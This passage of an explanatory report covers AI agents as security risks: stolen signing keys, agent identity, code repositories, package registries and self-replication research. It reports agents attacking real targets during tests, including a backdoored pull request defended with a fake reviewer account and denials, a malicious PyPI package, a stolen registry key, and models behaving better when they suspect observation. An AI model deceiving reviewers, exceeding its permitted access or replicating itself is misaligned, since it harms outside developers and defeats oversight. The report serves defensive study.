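The key should have worked only for personal email accounts. A separate flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let the key open business and government accounts too, so the group could enter almost any account on the service. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion would have been far narrower without this flaw. The case is evidence of what attackers can do with a signing key and a software error together, and a well-designed system would have contained the theft better.

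The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On June 15, a month after the earliest known break-in, a warning rule written by the department's own staff flagged unusual access to its mailboxes. The rule depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. Even with the warning, the activity could have passed for normal, and the same rule had raised false alarms before. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone in that time.

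Late in June, Microsoft stopped accepting the key and cleared the copies that other systems had stored. The group almost immediately tried to trick its former victims into revealing their passwords, which suggests that it had lost its access. But nine months later, after investigating 46 theories, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. The Board considered this worse than the loss of the key alone, because without knowing how the theft happened, Microsoft couldn't be sure that it had closed the way in.

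In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says a stolen signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with. Tokens forged with the key look legitimate to the systems that receive them.

### What is different about agents

Companies built their identity systems around employees, who have a manager, a start date and a leaving date. They later added service accounts for programs that repeat a fixed task. An AI agent can choose its own steps, as an employee does, but it is also a program, and a company may start thousands of copies and stop them all within hours.

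Developers are therefore tempted to give many agents the same credential, as OpenAI did with its package store. A shared credential is hard to cancel because cancelling it stops every agent that uses it. And if something goes wrong, the log records which credential was used but not which agent used it.

An agent may also work under the identity of the employee who assigned its task. This links the work to someone, but the logs may then attribute the agent's actions to the employee, such as deleting files while the employee was asleep. One aim of NIST's planned work is to let access systems tell agents and people apart (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

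Privileges also tend to accumulate. An agent might get access to a calendar in January, a customer database in March and a payment system in June, with a good reason each time. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that each of an agent's steps can be permitted even though nobody approved their combined effect. The problem grows when agents pass tasks and credentials to other agents, because the company may have no reliable record of who gave what to whom. Their paper proposes a way to manage such risks but doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

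As with service accounts, there may also be nobody to question a strange login to an agent's account. A service can send a warning to an employee's phone, but an agent has no phone and may have no assigned owner who could receive the warning instead.

### Defences and their costs

Short-lived credentials are the simplest defence against theft, but they need software that issues replacements automatically. If this software fails, everything that relies on it soon stops working. The software also needs a signing key, which replaces many small risks with one large one. This is usually worthwhile if the organisation protects the key properly.

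One way to protect a signing key is to keep it in dedicated hardware that signs tokens on request without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over a machine with permission to request signatures may still get tokens, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended this kind of isolated storage, but acknowledged that traditional hardware may not be able to handle the largest services.

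Some of the Board's other recommendations deal with forged tokens. A provider can record every token it issues and reject any that isn't in the record. Google rebuilt much of its identity system this way. The method would have exposed the forged Microsoft tokens, but it doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider to log their users in. A provider can also use a separate key for each customer, so a stolen key affects only one customer. Amazon's cloud service goes further and has customers sign each request, so someone who copies a request can at most repeat that action.

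At least one major cloud provider already used each of the practices on the Board's list, so they are technically possible. The Board did not estimate what they would cost a smaller company.

Giving every agent its own identity would let an organisation cancel one agent's access without affecting the others, and see in the logs what each one did. But it would also create a huge number of identities. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its July tests alone. Unless the organisation deletes each identity when its agent stops, it will create the leftover identities it is trying to avoid.

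Least privilege means giving an identity only the access its task requires. For agents, Kurtz and Krawiecka favour a strict version called zero standing privilege, in which an agent has no access until a task begins and loses it automatically when the task ends. This would limit what an agent could do with old permissions, though not with an account it had created elsewhere.

But it is hard to predict what an agent will need. If the limits are too tight, the task fails, and a model that doesn't give up easily may look for another way to finish it, as OpenAI's agent did when it could not reach Google Drive. Tight permissions are still worth having, but they work best if the agent can easily report that it is stuck and somebody reads the report.

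### Official work on agent identity

Official guidance specific to agents is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues published their paper in February 2026 to gather opinions for a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The paper consists largely of questions, including how to issue, update and cancel an agent's keys, whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and how to apply least privilege when the agent's actions "might not be fully predictable".

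The project would mostly adapt existing standards. OAuth already manages the permissions that applications grant one another, SPIFFE issues identities to running programs, and SCIM lets an organisation create and remove accounts across many systems at once. SCIM could make it much easier to remove an agent's official accounts when its work ends, but it would be less help with an account the agent had made for itself, which might not appear in the central records.

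The paper attracted over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk. By mid-November, the centre had published a summary of the responses and was still inviting comments, but had not yet drafted a project description, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) as its term for AI. The practice guide that NIST hopes to produce is therefore some way off.

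In a post about the comments, NIST argues that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades and that organisations can start now with existing good practice. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) gives government agencies and cloud providers draft recommendations on tokens, though these are not specific to AI.

The NCCoE project would begin with agents that an organisation runs itself and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. OpenAI's agents were untrusted outsiders to Hugging Face. They used real users' credentials, so even a perfect register of Hugging Face's own agents would not have identified them.

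## What could an AI gain through code repositories?

An AI system that got a malicious change accepted into a company's software would keep its access even after the company changed any password the system had stolen. The company would keep installing the altered software itself, and the malicious code would run whenever the software ran, with the same permissions, so the AI system would not need to log in again.

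### How a change gets in

Contributors usually edit their own copy of a program's code and then propose a change to the main version. GitHub calls this proposal a pull request. It shows every line the contributor wants to add or remove, so that someone responsible for the project (a maintainer, in open-source software) can read the change and ask for corrections. Meanwhile, an automated build assembles the program with the change and runs tests on it. If the tests pass and the maintainer is satisfied, they merge the change, and later versions of the program include it.

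An AI system could gain access or information from a code repository even if its changes are never merged. Private code often contains credentials and shows how a company's defences work. An automated build may also run a stranger's code before anyone has read it, and some build machines hold the credentials for publishing the finished program.

A merged change is much harder to get rid of. If a team merges a malicious change in March and discovers it in September, replacing every password in the company won't remove it. The engineers have to undo the change, check what their colleagues have built on top of it, publish a clean version and persuade everyone who installed the program in those six months to update. They also have to look for any accounts the code created or secrets it copied. The repository helps, though, because it records each change and the account that made it. Once the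 engineers know about one bad change, they can quickly list everything else from the same account.

### XZ Utils

Humans carried out the best-known attack of this kind. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In 2022, several other accounts, probably controlled by the same person or group, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on many of the machines that installed that version.

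Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor a month later while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the release had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few systems that people relied on every day.

Jia Tan had earned the right to publish XZ Utils releases and used no stolen credential. The attack mainly required patient work, over more than two years. It shows how much access a trusted contributor can gain, but it isn't evidence of whether an AI system would try to become one.

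### The AISI incident

In July 2026, an AI agent tried over about a day and a half to get malicious code into a real project. It was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. It ran its challenge 122 times with seven models, and in each run an agent had to find a protected piece of data in the network.

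AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs between July 25 and 28. Nine of these runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
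| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are not a fair comparison of the two models because, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), AISI has not established that they worked under matching conditions. Most of the 17 actions also came from a single agent.

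That agent searched the internet for anything connected to its challenge and found a GitHub repository whose name happened to match the theme of the simulated network. The repository led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched a record in the test environment. Neither developer was connected to AISI, but the agent concluded that if it altered software belonging to one of them, an automatic update would put the altered version on a machine inside the range. It spent 34 hours on this plan.

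The agent created a GitHub account and submitted a pull request that combined malicious code with a working bug fix. If the maintainer had merged it, the code would have compromised other developers of the project and anyone who later downloaded the program. The agent also emailed both developers under invented names. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, some of the messages carried malicious files meant to capture GitHub credentials so that the agent could merge the change itself.

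Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied it, edited its earlier work to look harmless and kept asking for the merge. It then used a second account, posing as an ordinary user of the software, to say it had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. A diagram reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, shows that the first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". The agent went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each after somebody objected to it.

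Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he told Reuters that the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He confirmed his suspicion by running the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access, and analysing it with Claude's help. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

Some of what the agents made on GitHub remained after their runs ended. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. GitHub suspended one account, and the agent appealed. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on July 28 but needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left behind.

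### What the test conditions explain

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure what the models could do at their best. It didn't tell the agents to avoid real people or to use the internet only for downloading tools, because it hadn't thought that models with safety training needed to be told.

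In some runs, AISI had also given agents working on the new, harder range the instructions for the old one. These agents wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed. But other agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this setup attacked real targets. The setup explains how an agent could reach GitHub and why no filter stopped it. It explains less well the invented reviewers and the public denials, which AISI had not anticipated. AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It also couldn't determine when, if ever, the agent recognised that its targets were real. It found no resulting real-world harm.

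AISI's researchers repeated the key moments in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They restarted the agent just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

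They then built 100 other simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and gave them to eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer.

One badly configured run therefore doesn't explain the AISI incident. The percentages are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so their rates may be low partly because they behaved better when they thought they were being observed. All 100 scenarios were hacking challenges, so the study provides no evidence about agents doing ordinary programming.

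When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to register an account. Claude Opus 5's reasoning mostly cited the limits of its task or the harm an attack would do. Ordinary checks on new accounts may therefore have prevented some attacks, but a more capable model might get past them.

### The draft change at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents got inside a company's private repositories, which AISI's did not. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Hugging Face found that the agents had gained write access to its private source code. They used it to make a draft change in one repository, which was closed without being merged. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly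 warns against concluding from this that the agents lacked write access.

The incident is also weak evidence that review works, because Hugging Face was already responding to the intrusion and locked the agents out that day. If it hadn't been, the same draft might have gone from a company account to a reviewer who had no reason to suspect it.

### Agents that already have access

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so many agents don't need to break in or create a fake contributor, because the companies that use them give them access. For example, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent Codex copies a customer's repository, writes and reviews code, and opens pull requests using a short-lived GitHub token. The article is about a flaw that could have exposed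 those tokens, but an agent can also propose a harmful change while using its token as intended.

Jia Tan needed about a year of useful work to gain a level of trust that a company may grant a coding agent on its first day. A harmful change from the agent would come from a familiar account, relate to work that somebody requested, and arrive among hundreds of harmless ones. Many companies also keep the settings for their servers and user accounts in repositories, so an approved change could create an account or expand an existing account's permissions without anybody stealing a credential. At an AI company, the code may include the software that monitors agents or trains the next model.

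A company can let an AI agent propose code changes without letting it merge them. This restriction offers much less protection if the person who approves the agent's changes no longer reads them.

The AISI and Hugging Face incidents don't show how often an agent would misuse this kind of access. In both, agents working on hacking challenges reached outside organisations. An agent with an ordinary programming task and all the access it needs would have less reason to look for a way around an obstacle, but more opportunity to do damage if it overstepped.

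### What can reviewers catch?

Reading speed limits human review. Ten engineers who each spend two hours a day reviewing code, at 20 minutes per change, can review 60 changes a day. If agents propose 240 a day, the engineers can spend five minutes on each, leave three quarters of them unread, or delay the work. The number of experienced reviewers has probably grown much more slowly than the number of public changes that GitGuardian counted on GitHub.

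GitGuardian found credentials in public changes written with Claude Code, which suggests that even simple mistakes get through. A leaked credential is one of the easier problems to detect automatically, and a subtle weakness designed to look like an ordinary bug is far harder to see. However, not all of the Claude Code changes had a reviewer, so GitGuardian's finding measures what people publish rather than how well review works.

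The AISI incident is only somewhat more encouraging. Review stopped the attack because a member of the public ran suspicious code safely and persisted when two apparent strangers contradicted him. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One success also isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many malicious changes reviewers have accepted.

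AI reviewers can keep pace with AI programmers, and Demir's use of Claude shows that they can help. When Järviniemi and colleagues replicated the incident, six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where, if asked directly, they said it would harm real people. A separate copy of a model, asked only whether a change is safe, might therefore object to a change that the copy writing the code would make. The researchers did not test this as a method of code review.

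But an AI reviewer has to read text that an attacker may have written. In the AISI incident, the agent hid instructions in a public bug report to manipulate the developer's AI coding assistant. Models also make poor judgments when asked directly. Mythos 5 sometimes inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may make the same mistake twice. AI review is most useful as a filter that lets people focus on sensitive code, such as anything that handles logins, permissions or publishing.

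### Defences

The simplest defence is to require approval from someone who did not write the change. For an agent's work, this should not be the employee who assigned the task, because that employee may be keen to see it finished. Companies can tolerate the delay, but a second review is often impossible in open-source software, where many widely used projects have only one active maintainer. The reviewer also has to be a known person. The invented user in the AISI incident could not approve anything, but a project that counted endorsements from any account would have been easier to fool.

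Protected branches enforce this rule technically. A branch is a line of development within a repository, and when the main one is protected, the hosting service refuses any change that lacks the required approvals and tests. This prevents both hurried employees and agents from skipping the review. Administrators can usually switch the protection off, so an agent that writes code shouldn't have administrator access to the repository.

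Companies can also keep the credentials for publishing a program off the machine that tests proposed changes. A separate machine can hold them and accept only merged code. A malicious proposal could then interfere with its own test but not release anything. This separation takes work to set up and maintain, and small projects often let one automated process do everything for convenience.

Reproducible builds protect the step between the source code and the finished program. Engineers set up the build so that the same source always produces a bit-for-bit identical program. Several parties can then build the program independently and compare their copies, and a difference may mean that somebody tampered with one of the build machines. If the source already contains malicious code, however, the copies will all contain it and still match. In the XZ Utils attack, the source package that Jia Tan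 released differed from the code in the public repository. Building that package twice would have reproduced the backdoor both times, so someone also had to compare the package with the repository.

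## How do package registries and software updates spread a compromise?

An AI system that altered one widely used program could gain access to thousands of organisations without attacking any of them directly, because their computers would download the altered version automatically. Companies use automatic updates because many updates fix security flaws, and a machine that waits for a person to approve each one stays vulnerable for longer.

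A compromise can spread further when packages share a component. Suppose 40 packages contain the same small component, and 500 companies install each package. One compromised version of the component could reach 20,000 companies, or fewer if some companies use several of the packages.

A package can run code during installation, before anyone uses the program, and this code has the permissions of whoever installed it. On a programmer's laptop or a build machine, those permissions often include access to passwords and keys. If the registry later removes the package, nobody else can install it from there, but existing copies and any accounts they created remain. The intruder still needs a way to receive information from the infected machines and time to use it.

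### SolarWinds

In 2020, Russian intelligence used an update channel to reach far more organisations than it went on to exploit. SolarWinds, a US company, made Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor their networks. The intruders broke into the system that built Orion and added a backdoor to new versions during the build. SolarWinds signed the altered updates and began publishing them in March, and customers installed them as usual. The backdoor was discovered only in December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

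SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had received an altered update to its Orion software. The US government later counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders had gone on to exploit, or roughly 0.6% of 18,000. The intruders apparently never used the backdoor at the other customers, but those customers still had to treat Orion as compromised and check whether anyone had broken in through it.

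The intruders had reasons to be selective, since each further break-in took skilled work and made discovery more likely. An AI system that could run thousands of agents would have less need to ration that work, so it might exploit a larger share of the recipients, though it would face the same risk of discovery.

### The npm worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found one that allowed publishing to npm, it released infected versions of the programmer's other packages, and anyone who installed those could spread it further. The worm infected more than 500 packages. A second version, Shai-Hulud 2, followed in November, and GitGuardian analysed the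 secrets it stole.

In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described a group called TeamPCP that was compromising widely used packages to steal credentials and extend its access. That month, a related worm infected packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites, and reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI replaced the certificates it uses to sign its apps. Someone with a stolen certificate could have made malicious software look like a genuine OpenAI product.

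People released these worms, but a single publishing credential can be enough to start a chain of infections that nobody has to direct.

### Mythos 5's package on PyPI

Before the AISI incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious code during another hacking test, as Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The model had to find a piece of data hidden in a made-up company's network. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

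Inside the simulated network, Mythos 5 found instructions for the company's new programmers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model decided to publish a package under the same name and wait for the simulated company to install it.

To do this it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It found no free number, so it tried to pay for one, using credentials for online payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency. These attempts also failed. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted, and registered an account.

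PyPI's checks on new accounts slowed Mythos 5 down considerably. Anthropic's later assessment numbers the model's actions up to 1,881. The model had settled on its plan by about action 70 and published the package at around action 1,400, so about 70% of the run passed in between. The delay could have prevented publication only if the length of the run had been limited.

Mythos 5 published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them was a security vendor's scanner, which leaked its credentials while running the package. The model used them to enter the vendor's live database. It had not targeted the vendor and had no prior information that the company existed. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

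In July, Anthropic described the 15 as real systems and identified one as a scanner. It now believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them. If so, no ordinary user installed the package. But at least one vendor had not isolated its scanner well enough, and removing the package from PyPI did not cancel the credentials the scanner had leaked.

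The model repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real, but this would not have changed how PyPI distributed the package.

### The RubyGems uploads

On May 11 and 12, 2026, somebody submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the main registry for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages as malicious.

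The security company Socket examined over 150 RubyGems packages and thought they did not look designed to infect large numbers of programmers, according to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026). Many had few or no downloads. The code in them collected pages from British council websites and published those pages back to RubyGems inside new packages. The pages were already public, so the motive was unclear.

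Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the uploads to a swarm of OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers worked from the public packages and had no access to the agents' reasoning. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as the author. An AI-text detector classified the samples the researchers tested as entirely AI-generated.

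Anyone can put "oai" in a name, and a detector can't tell which company's model wrote something. The better evidence is the resemblance to another incident in May, in which agents turned a German wiki into a message board while looking up information. OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that packages uploaded to RubyGems in June looked for 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages looked for different files, but 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also finds this resemblance the most convincing part of the case.

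OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved, but not that they wrote all 2,000 packages or attacked anything. It told the Wall Street Journal that the agents used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks" and retrieve public information, in a statement reproduced in The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026). *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that RubyGems cannot tell who wrote the packages. Attributing all of them to OpenAI's agents therefore still depends on the researchers' circumstantial evidence, which is strong for the packages that resemble the wiki agents' work and weaker for the rest.

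The agents' tasks may have been "benign", but the word describes their methods poorly. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had created large numbers of accounts, run their own code on a separate site that produces documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to steal the keys RubyGems users use to publish packages. Willison points out that one agent labelled its own program a "malicious crawler".

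Nobody has established whether the agents obtained any keys. In July, RubyGems announced in its *Security advisory* (2026) that a fault could have exposed some users' keys. The registry found no sign that anyone had misused them, but its logs covered only a recent period.

Successfully stealing a package owner's key would have been much more serious than publishing thousands of packages that hardly anyone downloaded. Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials, explains that a thief could have used the key to publish new versions of the owner's packages. The thief could also have added another owner, who might have kept access after the victim cancelled the key.

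Suspending new registrations ended the flood of packages, but the agents still published five more on May 26 and 27, and 83 more within three hours on June 18. They seem to have used RubyGems mainly to reach websites and store what they found, much as other agents used OpenAI's internal package store. If they had been trying to infect programmers, they would have needed packages that people wanted to install.

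### The substituted software image

During the July tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, an agent came closer to hijacking an update channel inside OpenAI. It targeted a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. OpenAI's package store kept copies of such images so that test machines could fetch them quickly.

OpenAI says that, starting on July 9, an agent got the store to save one of the agents' own images under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. The agent's test required it to break into a target machine. If that machine started from the substituted image, the agent would control it and could complete the task.

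The substitution worked. If OpenAI's test system had then created or restarted a suitable machine, that machine could have fetched and run the agent's image automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so. The agent was trying to access one target, but other tests that requested the same image could also have received the altered copy.

Machines can avoid this by requesting an image by its digest, a fingerprint that software calculates from the file's contents. An altered image has a different digest, so the machine rejects it even if the name is right. But somebody must approve a new digest for every new version, so many teams rely on names instead.

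On July 13, the agents took the package store's signing key by getting the store to process a Ruby package they had prepared. A registry has to open and read the packages it stores, so a malicious package can endanger the registry as well as the people who install from it.

### What signatures and build records prove

A valid signature on an update proves that somebody with the publisher's signing key signed that exact file. It also reveals any change that a person or program without the key makes to the file on its way to the customer. It doesn't prove that the file is safe, or that only the publisher has the key.

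The Update Framework, a design for secure update systems, limits the damage from a stolen key by giving several keys separate jobs. One key might be used to approve programs, and another to confirm that the list of available versions is up to date. An intruder who stole only the second could not approve a new program. The most important keys, which can replace the others, stay offline. The signed lists also expire, so if an intruder keeps a machine on an old version with known flaws, the machine will eventually detect a problem.

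Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign software without a permanent key. A publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as an email account, and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore records each signature in a public log. Customers can check which identity signed a file and when, and publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make. Someone who stole a publisher's login could still sign files, but the signatures would appear in the log.

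SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for build records, which identify the source code and build system that produced a file. At the higher levels, the build system signs the record, and the programmers whose code it builds can't forge it. A customer can then reject a package that somebody assembled on a laptop and uploaded with a stolen password. The record doesn't show whether the source code is harmless.

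Trusted publishing removes the permanent credential that the npm worms looked for. A project tells the registry which automated build may publish its packages, and the registry gives that build a short-lived token for each release. However, an attacker can also use this arrangement to keep access. Truffle Security notes that a thief with a RubyGems key could have registered their own trusted publisher, which might have kept working after the owner cancelled the key.

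None of these checks would have identified Mythos 5's package as malicious. The model had registered the account itself and nobody else owned the package name, so it could have supplied a valid signature and an accurate build record. Signatures would have helped only if the simulated company had a list of trusted publishers and refused packages from everyone else. A real company could also register the name before telling employees to install the package.

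### When the publisher's own build is compromised

SolarWinds signed the updates that intruders had altered with its real key, so customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. A build record might not have helped either, because it would have listed the correct source code and build system even though the intruders were inside that system.

In the 2026 TanStack attack, the attackers ran their code within the project's real release process. As a result, the infected packages carried valid build records with the correct source.

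The intruders added the backdoor to SolarWinds' Orion software during the build and left the stored source code clean. Reproducible builds could have exposed it, because an independently built copy would have differed from the published one unless the intruders controlled both build systems.

### What a 24-hour wait would have changed

Some package tools can refuse any version younger than a set age. This gives security companies time to examine a new version and the registry time to remove it if it is malicious.

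Mythos 5's package was online for about an hour before PyPI removed it. A company whose tools wait 24 hours before installing any new version would not have installed it. Publishing a second and third version would not have helped the model, because the wait applies to each version separately. Without the wait, any company machine that requested the package during that hour would have run the malicious code.

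The rule would probably not have prevented any of the 15 installations. If Anthropic is right that they were all made by security scanners, the scanners were installing new packages early on purpose. Waiting protects other users only because somebody tests the package in the meantime. The vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered would have been better protected if its scanner had held no working credentials for its other systems.

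Waiting also fails if the discovery takes longer than the wait:

| Malicious software | Approximate time before discovery | Would a 24-hour wait have protected users? |
|---|---:|---|
| Mythos 5's PyPI package | Under 1 hour | Yes |
| XZ Utils backdoor | 1 month | No |
| SolarWinds updates | 9 months | No |

PyPI caught Mythos 5's package quickly, but a more capable system might write malicious code that automated scanners miss. It could also publish harmless, useful code first and add malicious code much later, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils. The 24 hours would then pass without anyone reporting a problem.

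Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and AI models have made this much faster. A company that waits a day may be exposed to a publicly known flaw during that time. It can make an exception for urgent fixes, but then somebody has to decide which ones are urgent, and an intruder who controls a package can label a malicious version an emergency fix.

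## Can an AI obtain and keep computers of its own?

An AI system can use its footholds only while it is running, on hardware that somebody owns and could switch off. In experiments during 2026, AI agents broke into weakly protected machines and started working copies of publicly available models there without human help. Those models were small enough to run on one or two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether an agent could run a leading developer's largest model this way, or keep a machine after its owner noticed something wrong.

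### Three ways to keep running

An agent consists of a model and a much smaller program that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model selects. The two can run on different machines, so an agent could keep running without permission in three ways.

An AI system could copy its own weights to another machine. It would need access to the weights, which developers of hosted models (models that customers use over the internet) keep on their own servers, and enough GPUs to run the copy. The developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's hardware, so the best defence is to prevent the weights from being copied elsewhere.

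Instead of copying itself, an AI could install a different model on a machine it has obtained. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so guarding the original model's weights doesn't prevent this. The new model could receive the original's instructions and notes, but it would have only its own abilities. To stop the new model, somebody has to find the machine and shut it down.

Or the agent could move only the small program, which almost any computer could run, and keep calling its developer's model through an account, as ordinary customers do. It would need a way to pay or a stolen credential. The developer could stop it by closing the account, but would first have to work out which account the agent was using.

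### Early tests

Research on this question began with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 report from ARC Evals (later METR) by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues. They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as four abilities: making money, using it to obtain computing power, installing and improving itself on new systems, and changing its approach when a plan fails. They left out the ability to steal weights because they wanted to know what a model could do if somebody had already leaked its weights.

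Researchers tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks, all easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest ones. They often failed to open accounts with online services, so for most tasks the researchers gave them accounts, including one for renting cloud computers.

In 2024, METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

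The UK AI Security Institute then broke replication into 86 smaller tasks in 20 groups. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat. The models could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of a system with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would keep running. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine.

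At about the same time, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University reported a more alarming result in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters (individual weights).

These two studies, which Uuk and colleagues found in conflict, measured different things. The Fudan agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. RepliBench included harder steps, such as identity checks, but tested each one separately. A model could easily pass the Fudan test and fail parts of RepliBench.

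Both sets of results are out of date. Air and colleagues report that the Institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### Breaking into a server

An agent that can't rent a machine has to break into one. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), a team also led from Fudan, tested whether 19 models could do this in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*. They built 300 test servers, each running one program with a publicly known flaw and either one or three programs without known flaws. An agent received only the server's network address and had to gain the ability to run commands on the server.

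Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, closely followed by Claude Opus 4.5. The extra programs made little difference.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The agents had standard security tools that contain ready-made attacks on known flaws, nobody defended the servers, and a server counted as taken if any of three attempts worked. The 300 servers shared only 30 different flaws, and the agents had to get in but didn't have to copy anything. But the newest models in the test date from December 2025, and success correlated closely with a model's general ability, so current models would probably do better.

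### Starting a working copy

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a server, copy a model and its agent program there, and get the new copy to answer a request.

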